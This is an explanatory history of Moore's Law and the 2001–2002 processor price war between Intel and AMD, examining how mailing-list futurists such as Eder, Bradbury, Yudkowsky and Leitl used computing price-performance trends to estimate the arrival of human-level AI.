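# Moore's Law, the processor price cuts of 2001 and 2002, and the timing of human-level AI

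## Chips, AI forecasts and the question in 2001 and 2002

Moore's Law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number would double every year. Later versions lengthened the interval, and the name became shorthand for progress in chip manufacturing generally, as the economist Kenneth Flamm explains in a paper on chip prices. Around 2001 people usually gave the doubling time as 18 months, but they also used the term Moore's Law loosely for growth in computer speed or in computing power per dollar.

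In 2001 and 2002 Intel and its rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) cut their processor prices steeply, in some cases by more than half within months. During those years engineers also warned that the manufacturing technology behind Moore's Law might reach its limits in about ten years. Both developments mattered to a small group of writers and internet correspondents who expected human-level AI, a machine able to do the intellectual work a person can, and based their estimates of when it would arrive partly on the price of computing.

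### Chips and how people measured them

A transistor is a very small electronic switch. A processor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, does arithmetic and logic by turning millions of them on and off. In mid-2001 the fastest Pentium 4, then Intel's leading processor for personal computers, had 42 million transistors, according to a news story that the novelist Damien Broderick (2002) quoted in *Re: Ye olde Moore's Law paper*, an email to fellow futurists. That June, Intel (2001) forecast in *Intel Researchers Build World's Fastest Silicon Transistors* that processors would have a billion transistors by about 2007. Reaching a billion would have taken about four and a half doublings in six years, or one every 16 months.

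Feature size is the width of the smallest structures that a manufacturer can print on a chip. In 2002 it was 130 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Dividing a transistor's length and width by the square root of 2, about 1.4, halves its area, so twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon. The programmer Hal Finney (2002), in *Moore's Law hitting the wall in 10 years*, wrote that Moore's Law required one such shrink every 18 months, or every two years in the slower version of the law. The step from 130 to 90 nanometres, which Finney expected in 2003, is one shrink.

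Manufacturers make chips in fabrication plants, which print circuits onto thin discs of silicon. Moving to a smaller feature size means re-equipping a plant or building a new one, and either is expensive. Edwards and Reinhardt (2001) reported in the Business Week article *Intel inside the War Room* that Intel planned $7.5 billion of capital spending for 2001, much of it for newer chipmaking methods.

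Clock speed is the number of timing ticks a processor gets through in a second, and one gigahertz is a billion ticks per second. It is only a rough guide to how much work a processor does, because designs differ in how much they do per tick. MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, measures the work more directly, where an instruction is one elementary command such as "add these two numbers". A TFlop is one trillion arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a decimal point, and a gigaflop is a thousandth of that. Dani Eder (2002), in *Hardware Progress*, estimated that a cheap AMD chip running at 1.3 gigahertz could do 1.375 of these operations per tick, or about 1.8 gigaflops. At that rate, one TFlop took about 560 processors, and a real program would have needed more, since few programs keep a processor working at its best speed.

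### The processor market in 2001

Intel sold roughly four out of five processors for personal computers, and AMD sold nearly all the rest. *Intel Price Cuts To Help Consumers, Hurt Chip Makers* (Goodin, 2001), an April Wall Street Journal report, cited Mercury Research estimates that Intel's share had slipped from 81.5% to 77.1% while AMD's had risen from 17.1% to 21.2%. It was Intel's fifth loss of share in six quarters.

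The two companies had spent early 2000 racing to sell the first one-gigahertz chip, and both made record profits doing it. Then the dot-com boom ended and demand for computers fell. Edwards and Reinhardt reported that Intel's operating profit for the first quarter of 2001 was 75% lower than a year before. Analysts expected its sales for the year to fall as much as 20% below the record $33.7 billion of 2000, which would be the first annual decline in 15 years. Customers across the industry were cancelling orders, and chipmakers faced months of unsold stock. Goodin quoted the analyst Rob Enderle, who predicted a big year for price wars because the industry had far more manufacturing capacity than demand. A fabrication plant is expensive even when idle, so a chipmaker in a slump has good reason to keep selling at prices it would have refused a year earlier.

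By the autumn both companies were doing badly. eWeek's *Economy Takes Toll on Tech* (2001) reported that Intel's third-quarter income fell 96% from a year before. AMD lost about $187 million in the same quarter despite near-record sales of its main processors. Even so, Intel's market share rose by less than 1 percent from the second quarter to the third, and AMD's fell by less than 1 percent. Lower prices did not lead some large customers to buy more. A planner at an Oklahoma state agency with about 7,500 desktop computers told eWeek that an order for 500 machines would stay at 500 whatever the price.

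### The forecasters and their mailing lists

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had helped make the link between chips and AI dates familiar. In a 1998 essay, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he estimated that matching overall human behaviour would take about 100 million MIPS, and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil drew long-term graphs of price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys. When a critic suggested that Kurzweil had picked the points to suit the curves, he replied in *One Half an Argument*, on the website Edge, that adding more devices only made the exponential trend clearer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had also published an estimate in 1998, based on the brain's computing power and the growth of hardware.

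Much of the argument over what each month's chip news meant for such dates took place on email lists, where every subscriber received every message and could reply to the whole list. Two of these lists matter most here.

The Extropians list was the older of the two. It belonged to the Extropy Institute, a small organisation that promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of body and mind. In *Re: The Extropian Principles*, Finney (1996) recalled joining in August 1991 and thought the list was about five years old. *A double feature on the extropians*, a retrospective on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the group as techno-optimist libertarians and names Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as prominent members. In the Roots of Progress newsletter, a founder of the institute recalled the novelist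 Charles Stross saying that the ideas in *Accelerando* came from years of following the list.

By late 2000 the Extropy Institute's mailing lists were unmoderated and free for anyone to join, according to E. Shaun Russell (2000) of the institute in *Re: Extropians Mailing List*, though after a bout of personal attacks new members had to give a telephone number and a home address. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), one of the most active members, thought even this requirement would kill the list, and wrote in the same exchange that its main use was as a "de facto major rendezvous point for futurists". In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) had praised the quality of the conversation but passed on a repeated complaint that members spent too little time discussing practical matters.

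SL4 was a newer and narrower list. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked ideas about the future by how startling people find them. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000 and lists superintelligent AI and existential risks among its subjects. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, was founded that July. On the lists, "the Singularity" meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change members expected to follow. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with moderators and a preference for advanced topics over the basics. The two communities overlapped, and SL4 held its first live chat on a server lent by the Extropy Institute.

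On the subject of chips the same few people turn up again and again. Robert Bradbury, who had founded a company to study ageing, was the most hopeful. In *RE: near-term processing power growth* (2000), Bradbury called the dates that Moravec and Kurzweil gave for brain-equivalent computers, after 2020, very conservative. When Intel announced its 20-nanometre transistors, Bradbury (2001), in *Moore's Law good thru 2007*, worked forward from the news to cabinet-sized machines with a significant fraction of a brain's processing power around 2010. Yudkowsky expected great things of AI but was harder to impress with any single advance. IBM had found a way to make chips 35% faster, and Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Moore's Law*, answered that this was "only seven months worth of Moore's Law". (With an 18-month doubling time it is nearer eight.)

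Spike Jones tracked progress through a volunteer project that uses ordinary computers to search for very large prime numbers. In *doubling time and singularity*, Jones (2001) suggested the size of the largest known prime as one possible measure of how fast human knowledge doubles, and reported how much the newest Intel chips had sped up the search. Eugene Leitl (2001) replied in the same thread that the metric was "highly skewed" and that the gain was below what Moore's Law would give and already levelling off.

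### How far the posts stand for opinion at the time

Nearly all of this record is informal. People wrote within a day or two of a news story, for readers who shared most of their assumptions, and nobody reviewed the arithmetic first. Bradbury (2001), in *Intel invents beakthrough in transistor design*, took another Intel announcement as a sign of the Singularity and joked that at least three other people would send the list the same item within two days.

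*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), a LessWrong post, counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day. The earliest years are missing from the archive. Harvey Newstrom, quoted by Yudkowsky (1999) in *Re: Nextropians*, explained that the list was once for paying members only and that nobody archived its early days. This gap does not affect 2001 and 2002. A more serious problem is that people chose to join the list, and those who thought human-level AI impossible or dull had little reason to.

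Numbers in the posts also look firmer than the writers intended. Jones put the chance of living to see the Singularity at about 60%, and Jones (2001), in *Re: CULTURE: Chicago Tribune on Futurists*, reproduced the argument that followed. Leitl saw no way to give a meaningful probability without a fixed date. Yudkowsky answered that an insurance company sets a premium without knowing the day its customer will die. Later that year, a reader took literally the runaway doubling in Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* and calculated that the curve would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky (2001) protested in *Re: The Dazzle Effect* that the doubling was "a metaphor, not a projection" and that the process could not begin until human-equivalent AI researchers existed.

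In March 2002 Leitl forwarded Eder's SL4 post on hardware prices to the Beowulf list, whose members built clusters out of ordinary computers. Robert G. Brown (2002), a physicist at Duke University, replied in the *Hardware Progress* thread within two hours. He called Eder's way of comparing systems "moderately naive" and supposed that it was meant more for fun than as a serious forecast. SL4's own subscribers could be just as critical of the details. In January 2004, when the price posts were still appearing, J. Andrew Rogers (2004) objected on SL4 that the standard speed test behind such figures measured one narrow kind of calculation and was almost meaningless for most programs.

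The posts are good evidence of how technically literate enthusiasts reasoned and which objections they had already met, but not of what AI researchers or chip engineers generally believed. Brown is a single physicist and cannot fill that gap.

### Two questions

A processor can become cheaper because it costs less to make or because its maker accepts a smaller profit, so a price cut alone doesn't show that chip technology is still advancing. Both explanations were available in 2001. Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, told Business Week that the new manufacturing methods could lower costs by 30%, while analysts blamed the price war on idle plants and lost market share. In November, the Los Angeles Times' *Intel May Slow Chip Price Cuts* (2001) reported an analyst's forecast that Intel would cut prices less in the coming year because supplies had tightened. The same story reported Intel's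 announcement of a transistor able to switch a trillion times a second. A reader who judged technical progress by prices alone would have taken the forecast as a bad sign, even though Intel announced the transistor the same day.

In May 2002, Finney wrote that replacing the existing chip technology within ten years looked like "a crazy long shot", and that without a replacement Moore's Law would fail or at least falter. Eder assumed that 100 TFlops would be enough for human-level AI and expected the hardware to become cheaper than human labour within four years. On that reasoning, a stall, meaning a lasting slowdown or end of growth in price-performance, would push the date back. Brown doubted that more hardware was the key, arguing that nobody yet understood how intelligence works and that existing computers might already be capable of it "if we only knew how".

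## What was supposed to keep doubling

Finney's warning of May 2002 was about how many transistors manufacturers could keep fitting on a chip, while Eder's estimate was about how much arithmetic a dollar would buy. People on the lists called both of these Moore's Law, along with several other things, although a doubling time that is right for one can be badly wrong for another.

People used the name "Moore's Law" for trends in five quantities: transistors per chip, cost per transistor, clock speed, speed on real programs, and price-performance (computing speed per dollar). Cost per transistor is what a manufacturer spends to make each one, although most published figures are based on what buyers paid. Speed on real programs is how quickly a computer finishes a given job, which depends on its memory and software as well as its processor.

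Jones unintentionally showed how much a doubling time depends on the choice of measure. Using the largest known prime as a measure of knowledge, Jones calculated in December 2001 that the record had recently been doubling every 11.9 seconds. Counting the prime's digits instead would have given a doubling time of about two and a half years.

### Moore's statements of 1965 and 1975

In 1965 Moore ran the research laboratory at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, and *Electronics* magazine asked him to forecast the industry's next ten years. Moore recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) that a chip then cost significantly more than the same circuit built from separate parts, and that the military was the main customer. He wanted to tell readers that chips would become the cheap way to make electronics.

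Moore's argument started from manufacturing cost. A simple chip cost about as much to make as a more complicated one, so each added component lowered the average cost per component, until defects spoiled so many chips that the average rose again. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (November 2002), a critical history by Ilkka Tuomi, puts the number of components that gave the lowest average cost at about 10 in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. Moore plotted the few devices he had data for, from a single transistor of 1959 to a laboratory chip with about 60 components, and they lay close to a line that represented a doubling every year. He extended the line to 1975 and got about 65,000 components. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth in five years, which is equivalent to halving every 18 months.

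In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, gave a talk on how his forecast had turned out. He split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and smaller components had made them about 32 times denser. Together these gave a factor of 640, but the chip he was trying to explain had about 64,000 components. He attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning better layouts that wasted less space.

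Moore expected growth from cleverer design to run out, because the newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left to remove. Cleverer design had supplied between six and seven of the 16 doublings that make up a factor of 64,000. Moore rounded that share to half. Without it, a doubling would take two years instead of one.

Moore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to two only around 1980, because Intel had a series of dense new memory chips, called charge-coupled devices, nearly ready. These failed as memories because stray radiation from the packaging material wiped out stored data, and the slowdown came at once. Moore thought yearly doubling had held for ten years and gave a specific reason why it would stop, so his account doesn't fit Kurzweil's later description of the change as Moore correcting an error.

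It is less certain whether Moore's forecast had held. Tuomi points out that the 64,000-component chip did not exist in 1975, and that the device Moore used as his latest example stored only 16,384 bits. But each bit took more than one component to store. An ordinary Intel memory chip of the same capacity, introduced that year, had roughly 16,000 transistors and as many capacitors, or about 33,000 components. Growing from 60 to 33,000 components in ten years took nine doublings, or one every 13 months. Moore had forecast ten, which is close for an extrapolation from a handful of points.

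Tuomi's other complaint, that Moore changed what he was measuring, is harder to answer. In 1965 Moore described the chip with the lowest cost per component, but in 1975 he described the most complex chip anyone could make. The two could have very different numbers of components. Intel's 8080 processor of the mid-1970s had 4,500 transistors. When Moore redrew the curve in 1979, he labelled it a limit, and most of Intel's recent chips had between a tenth and a thousandth of the components it showed.

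### Where the 18 months came from

In 2000, Moore told an interviewer, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." According to Tuomi, Moore explained that the 18-month figure came from a colleague at Intel who had combined the two-year rule with the rise in clock speed. If a chip has more transistors working on each clock tick and also ticks faster, its overall speed should grow faster than either its transistor count or its clock speed.

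Tuomi doubted this explanation because clock speeds in personal computers rose only about fourfold in the first decade, and people were already quoting 18 months in the 1980s. But even that slow rise is enough to give roughly 18 months. Fourfold in ten years is 0.2 doublings a year. Transistor counts that double every two years add 0.5, for a total of 0.7 doublings a year, or one every 17 months. This method makes the crude assumption that a chip with twice the transistors does twice the work per clock cycle.

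The 18-month figure began as an estimate of the doubling time for processor speed, and people later applied it to transistor counts. Until the spring of 2002, Intel claimed on its website that Moore had predicted in 1965 that transistor counts would double every 18 months. The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the chip industry's joint technology plan, defined Moore's Law as a doubling of components per chip every 18 months, but used a three-year doubling time for its own near-term processor forecasts.

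### Transistor counts, transistor costs and clock speeds

Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. That is just over 14 doublings in 29 years, or one about every 25 months. Had the count doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.5 billion transistors.

Progress within those 29 years was uneven. Tuomi fitted trends to Intel's processors and found that transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months in the years after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. By 1997 the Pentium II had fewer than half the transistors it would have had if the count had doubled every two years since 1971. Intel then made up most of the gap in three years, partly by moving cache, a small and fast memory, from separate chips onto the processor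 itself. In 1998 this raised the transistor count of its cheap Celeron processor from 7.5 million to 19 million in a couple of months, with no change in clock speed.

Cost per transistor does not necessarily halve when the number of transistors on a chip doubles, because chipmakers price silicon by area. Moore writes that finished silicon has sold for about a billion dollars an acre for as long as he has been in the business. At a fixed price per acre, packing transistors twice as densely halves the cost of each. Making the chip twice as large also doubles the count, which speeds up Moore's Law, but the chip then costs about twice as much, so each transistor costs about the same.

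Memory chip prices are the closest thing to a long record of transistor prices. A price index that Tuomi cites fell by 41% a year in the late 1970s (halving every 16 months), 37% a year in the early 1980s (every 18 months) and about 19% a year from 1986 to 1996 (about every 40 months). A forecaster who extended the 1985 trend through the next decade would have predicted much too large a fall in prices.

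Clock speed grew even more slowly for most of the period. After rising fourfold in the first decade, it grew somewhat less than tenfold between 1986 and 1995, doubling every three years or slightly less. Then it began rising much faster, and buyers started to judge computers by it. In December 2000 an Extropians subscriber who had read that a 2 gigahertz Pentium 4 got only as much done as a 1 gigahertz Pentium III asked whether Moore's Law was about clock speed or performance. Bradbury answered that Intel had doubled the number of stages in the Pentium 4's pipeline, the series of small steps a processor uses to handle each instruction. This allowed a faster clock, and Intel was betting that buyers would look at clock speed rather than test results. A year later Bradbury said the chip was a "lemon" until Intel could run it at 2 to 3 gigahertz.

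### Jones, Leitl and the prime search

In October 2001 Jones reported that the volunteer project's prime-search program ran ten times faster on a current machine than on a 400-megahertz Pentium II, the state of the art three and a half years earlier. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, so the doubling time was just under 13 months. Doubling every 18 months would have made the program only five times faster.

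The extra factor of two probably came from a new instruction in the Pentium 4. The fastest version on sale that autumn ran at 2 gigahertz, five times the clock speed of the old machine. In December Jones added that the Pentium 4 tested primes twice as fast as a Pentium III with the same clock speed. If those were the machines in the October comparison, five times two accounts for the whole gain. Wei Dai, a programmer on the list, traced the doubling to the new instruction, which let the chip do two large multiplications at once. A program that multiplied few large numbers would have gained much less. One subscriber had read that the Pentium 4 did half as much per tick as its predecessor, while Jones found that it did twice as much, because the two claims were about different programs.

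Leitl made two objections to the October figure. The first was that "Moore's law doesn't talk about performance, just integration density." Moore's own statements support this. The second concerned memory. Leitl suggested timing how fast a computer reads a long run of neighbouring data and how fast it reads data scattered at random, and predicted that the gap between the two would keep widening. A processor gains little from a faster clock while it waits for scattered data, so a program that relies on such data would have improved much less than the prime search. The year before, Bradbury had similarly noted that in the Pentium 4, the rate at which data could travel between memory and processor already limited many operations.

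In the December thread, Jones also reported that 620 Pentium 4s, out of the project's roughly 8,000 machines, had raised its total output by nearly half. That would make each Pentium 4 worth about six of the other machines. Leitl's objection that the gain was "sub-Moore" is hard to defend. Leitl gave no figures, and had said in October that Moore's Law did not cover performance at all. The one dated comparison Jones had offered was twice as good as an 18-month doubling.

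Leitl had a stronger case in calling the prime search a skewed measure. Leitl wrote that AMD's Athlon was cheaper than the Pentium 4 and slightly faster on most programs. Leitl also expected that recompiling the prime program (translating it into machine instructions again) with a newer tool might speed it up on the Athlon by 30% to 40%, with no change to the hardware.

### Price-performance since 1940

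The most careful long-run estimates of the cost of computing available at the time were in *The Progress of Computing*, a July draft by the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2001). He collected data on 107 devices, from hand calculation and mechanical adding machines to then-current personal computers, and estimated what a fixed amount of calculation cost on each. The cost included running the machine and buying it, with the purchase price spread over its working life. He derived the performance of early machines from their memory, their word length and the time they took to add and multiply, and used standard test programs for recent ones.

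Nordhaus found little progress before 1940. From then until 2001, price-performance grew by an average of 55% a year. The doubling time is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so 55% growth gives log 2 / log 1.55, or 1.58 years (about 19 months). Nordhaus put the recent rate at about 80% a year. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a survey of such estimates by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, applies that rate to the whole period since 1980. At that rate, price-performance doubles about every 14 months.

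The average hides large swings. Converted to doubling times, the draft's estimates for each decade, after inflation, are:

| Period | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 15 months |
| 1950–1960 | 20 months |
| 1960–1970 | 44 months |
| 1970–1980 | 27 months |
| 1980–1990 | 13 months |
| 1990–2001 | 14 months |

Nordhaus's draft puts the improvement since 1980 at 58% a year in one place and the current rate at about 80% in another, but both figures describe much the same growth. The 58% is a logarithmic, or continuously compounded, rate, equal to about 79% a year in the ordinary sense. The two kinds of rate are easy to confuse, and Nordhaus seems to have done so himself when he wrote that computing power was growing a hundredfold each decade. Ordinary growth of 58% a year would produce that increase, while 80% a year would produce one of more than 350-fold.

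The long-run figure also fell as the data improved. Nordhaus kept the 55% in a September 2001 version, but by March 2002, with 187 devices and a revised measure of performance, had lowered it to close to 50%, a doubling time of nearly 21 months. A change of that size matters little over the whole period from the 1940s, and Nordhaus acknowledged that economics in this area is "a one-digit science". The figures for individual decades are less reliable. The slowest decade was the 1960s in the draft but the 1970s in the final version, published in 2007.

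Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* tracks several quantities across the same set of machines. Between the typical computer of the 1980s and that of the 1990s, clock speed doubled about every 28 months and computing power about every 15 or 16, while the cost of a given amount of computing halved about every 11 months. Much of this fall in cost came from computers getting cheaper, which clock speeds and transistor counts don't measure.

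### Tuomi against Kurzweil

In his history of Moore's Law, Tuomi argued that the common versions of the law had never been valid and that neither chips nor computer prices had followed a steady exponential. He also argued that limits on demand, which the industry had so far escaped, would soon make the law an even worse guide. Kurzweil, who based his dates for AI on exponential curves like these, replied in September 2003 that price-performance was doubling about once a year.

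Tuomi and Kurzweil disagree less about transistor counts than their tone suggests. Tuomi was right that the count did not double every 18 months. That rate gives a figure about 35 times too high by 2000. But calling Moore's Law "never valid" goes too far, because Moore's two-year version, started from the chip of 1971, overshoots the Pentium 4 by only a quarter. Kurzweil's case did not depend on the 18-month rate, since he was arguing about the cost of computing.

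Tuomi made a mistake about prices that hurts his case. He relied on quality-adjusted price indexes, which correct for the fact that newer computers do more. One such index for desktop computers fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year in the early 1990s and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi converted these rates into halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months and concluded that the cost of computing had not been halving every 18 months. But he had calculated how long something growing at those rates takes to double. A price that falls by 41% a year keeps 59% of its value each year and halves in 16 months. The correct halving times are about 42, 20 and 16 months. His own source therefore shows that the 18-month claim was false for the 1980s and roughly true for the early 1990s, and that prices fell faster than claimed at the end of the decade.

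He had another estimate for the late 1990s, in which prices fell by only 17% a year, which means they halved every 45 months. Experts' estimates from nearly the same data could differ by a factor of almost three, so Tuomi was justified in saying that nobody knew how to measure these prices properly.

Even a perfect index of this kind would not resolve the disagreement with Kurzweil, because it tracks the price of a whole personal computer, including the screen, keyboard and disk drive, which did not improve as processors did. The usual indexes also value a computer by its parts and specifications, such as memory and clock speed, and not by the work it does. Nordhaus compared this with estimating the price of a Mozart recording from the price of musicians and instruments. His measure of computing cost fell about four times as fast as the official American index between 1970 and 2001. Issues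 in Science and Technology's *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age* likewise found that chip prices, holding performance constant, fell considerably faster than chip capacity grew. Tuomi's slow figures and Kurzweil's fast ones can therefore both be right.

Nordhaus's doubling time of 14 months since 1980 is close to Kurzweil's one year, but it is weak independent support because Nordhaus took much of his early data from Moravec and some from Kurzweil. He also says in the July draft that he could not find reliable figures for eight of the oldest machines. A separate dataset, described by AI Impacts, provides a better check. The philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed it in 2008 and found that in its most recent years, instructions per second per dollar rose tenfold every 3.5 years, a doubling time of just under 13 months. Kurzweil's figure is therefore about right for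 the two decades before he wrote.

Kurzweil and Tuomi did disagree about whether the growth was regular. Kurzweil held that doubling times were themselves getting shorter over the long run. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, a later statistical study, could not reject that hypothesis, but this is weaker than confirming it. In Nordhaus's decade-by-decade figures, the doubling time nearly triples between the 1940s and the 1960s and then shrinks again. Tuomi had the stronger case here, because a trend that slowed that much once, when no physical limit was near, could do so again.

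Small differences in doubling time build up quickly. Tuomi's example covers the 40 years for which people often claimed that Moore's Law had held. Doubling every year over that period multiplies a quantity by about a trillion, while doubling every three years multiplies it by about 10,000, a difference of a factor of 100 million.

### The quantity behind the AI dates

Eder's kind of forecast depends on when somebody can afford a given amount of computing, and therefore on price-performance. The speed of a single chip matters less, because a buyer who wants more computing can add processors. In 2002, about 560 of them would have made up one TFlop. Smaller transistors and faster clocks bring the forecast date nearer only if they make computing cheaper.

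This assumes that the work divides well among many processors and that data reaches them in time. Leitl's point about memory applies fully here, and Bradbury doubted that existing programming languages, or programmers, would adapt well to very large numbers of processors. Ideally, a forecaster would measure price-performance on the intelligent program itself, but nobody had written it, so forecasters used general measures such as MIPS and TFlops.

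The predicted date of human-level AI depends partly on which measure of computing per dollar is used. AI Impacts reports that in Sandberg and Bostrom's data, MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years over the long run, while arithmetic operations per dollar, of the kind Eder counted, grew tenfold every 7.7 years. If human-level AI needed a thousand times more computing per dollar, reaching that level would take about 17 years at the first rate and about 23 at the second.

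## Whether price cuts showed that computing was getting cheaper to make

When the price of a processor halves, a buyer gets twice as much computing per dollar, whatever the reason for the cut. But the reason matters when extending the trend ten or twenty years ahead, because manufacturers may keep finding cheaper ways to make chips but can't keep giving up profit indefinitely. Intel and AMD cut prices for both reasons in 2001 and 2002.

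### The price war

Goodin reported that Intel's price cuts on some of its fastest chips would reach 50% to 60% by the end of April 2001. Analysts had expected cuts of about 20%. One analyst predicted that a new 1.7 gigahertz Pentium 4 would come out at about $700 and drop to about $350 within a week. Intel launched the chip at $352, according to eWeek's *Intel Goes for Broke* (2001). Analysts expected computers containing it to cost about $2,000. Six months earlier, a computer at that price was half as fast.

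The Los Angeles Times reported that Intel cut prices by an average of 40% in August and another 23% in October. The October average seems to cover only the chips whose price changed. eWeek's *Intel, AMD Cut Chip Prices* (2001) noted that Intel kept the same prices for five of its eight Pentium 4s, and the cuts on the other three (29%, 27% and 12%) average 23%. In August AMD had cut the price of its fastest Athlon by 49% to $253, and then to $130 within a week. A price list in Tom's Hardware's *Intel Beats AMD To 2 GHz* (2001) shows that the fastest Athlon then cost less than the slowest Pentium 4.

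By late November Intel had cut the price of the Pentium 4 by as much as 84% in a year. The deepest cut was probably on one of the slower versions, which by then sold for $133. An 84% cut to $133 implies a starting price of about $830.

Intel cut prices to win back customers. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel, AMD Expected to Trim Chip Prices* credited the price war with winning back 0.8 points of market share for Intel in the third quarter. A Morningstar analyst described Intel's attitude to eWeek as "we're going to cut prices because we can." AMD's spokeswoman said Intel was discounting the Pentium 4 because the chip wasn't a great product and Intel was having trouble selling it.

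The price cuts hurt both companies in the third quarter, when Intel's income fell 96% and AMD lost about $187 million. AMD's loss is the stronger evidence that costs had not fallen as far as prices, because its sales were close to a record. If all its costs had halved along with its prices, its profit on each chip would have halved too, but it would still have made money. AMD's chairman, Jerry Sanders, told eWeek that "aggressive pricing" had hurt earnings.

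The cuts resumed after a quiet winter. In April 2002, eWeek's *Intel to Cut Chip Pricing by 57%* (2002) reported that the 2.2 gigahertz Pentium 4, Intel's fastest, would go from $562 to $241 in six weeks, and by the summer it sold for $241. In July Intel was laying off 4,000 people. An analyst quoted in eWeek's *Intel Moves Up Pentium 4 Price Cuts* (2002) said Intel moved its October cuts up to the start of September because it was unsure of demand. When a 2.8 gigahertz chip arrived in late August, the price of the 2.53 gigahertz chip, previously the fastest, dropped from $637 to $243. eWeek's *Intel Cuts Chip Prices* (2002) attributed the next round of cuts to a stock of unsold processors.

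### Why a processor gets cheaper

*Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2002) explains that a wafer, the disc of silicon on which manufacturers print chips, costs about the same to process whatever is on it, so the cost of each chip falls when a wafer yields more working ones. Manufacturers can increase that yield by shrinking the chips' features to fit more chips on a wafer, by reducing the number of defective chips, or by using larger wafers. In 2002 they were moving from wafers 200 millimetres across to wafers of 300 millimetres, which have 2.25 times the area.

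Only the first of these can keep lowering costs every few years. Manufacturers seldom change the size of their wafers. Defects fall quickly in the first months of a new product, until about 90% of the chips work, and then the improvement stops. The next design starts with a high defect rate again.

A processor also loses value as it ages, even if it costs the same to make. According to *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2005), Intel's chips of the 1990s typically went on sale at $600 to $1,000 and ended below $100. Each chip cost $50 to $100 to make once production had stabilized. One Pentium sold for $1,000 in early 1994 and $800 at the end of that year, when it cost $53 to make. Intel could have cut that $800 price by 90%, to $80, without any improvement in manufacturing.

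Faster chips did not necessarily cost more to make than slower ones. Intel printed chips of several speeds on the same wafer, tested them, and charged more for the fastest. An analyst at MicroDesign Resources, the firm that supplied Aizcorbe's cost estimates, said that "speed is free". Intel cut the price of the 2.53 gigahertz Pentium 4 by 62% in August 2002 because it was no longer the fastest chip on sale, as happens to every processor. eWeek's *Intel Takes Ax to Processor Prices* (2002) noted that Intel's deepest discounts usually came in May and August, ahead of slow summer sales and the return to school.

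Old chips therefore fall in price every year, but the fall is a sign of progress only if the chip that replaces them does more for the same money. In the email thread about Eder's hardware prices, Brown argued that chipmakers normally tried to make processors faster at a constant price rather than cheaper. They kept a high margin because they had few competitors and their customers were not very sensitive to price. In 2001 a competitor was taking Intel's customers, and Intel's margin shrank.

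A company that lowers prices by accepting a thinner margin has to accept an even thinner one to lower them again, and Intel could not do that indefinitely. Weak demand lowers prices mainly by reducing margins, and demand can recover. The launch price of Intel's fastest processor fell from $990 in March 2000 to $562 in August 2001, but was back up to $637 by August 2002. A permanent saving in manufacturing would not explain that increase.

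### What a cut is worth in months

The conversion that Yudkowsky used to play down IBM's 35% speed gain, as only seven months of Moore's Law, works for price cuts too. Dividing the old price by the new one gives the increase in computing per dollar. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is the number of doublings, and each doubling counts for 18 months:

| Change | Computing per dollar, compared with before | Equivalent at an 18-month doubling time |
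|---|---|---|
| Cut expected in April 2001 (20%) | 1.25 times | 6 months |
| IBM's 35% speed gain, at the same price | 1.35 times | 8 months |
| Intel's average cut, August 2001 (40%) | 1.67 times | 13 months |
| A 50% cut | 2 times | 18 months |
| 2.2 gigahertz Pentium 4, spring 2002 (57%) | 2.3 times | 22 months |
| Deepest Pentium 4 cut in a year (84%) | 6.25 times | 48 months |
| 1 gigahertz Athlon, March 2000 to August 2001 (91%) | 11 times | 63 months |

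Leitl replied to Yudkowsky that gains like IBM's add up, and listed two earlier ones, copper wiring and a layer of insulation under the transistors. Three gains of 35% would equal nearly two years of progress under Moore's Law. The two views are compatible, because the long-run trend consists of many such improvements, including IBM's. IBM expected to take two years to bring the new chips to market.

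The 84% cut would represent four years of technical progress in one year, but Intel made no manufacturing advance on that scale in 2001. Moving to the next feature size halves the area of a transistor, which by itself accounts for at most 18 months of progress.

Changes in margin can account for part of the difference. A chip's price is its production cost divided by one minus the gross margin. Suppose a chip costs $40 to make and sells for $100, a margin of 60%. If the manufacturer accepts a margin of 50%, the price drops to $80. That 20% cut equals six months of price decline under Moore's Law, although neither the chip nor the factory has changed.

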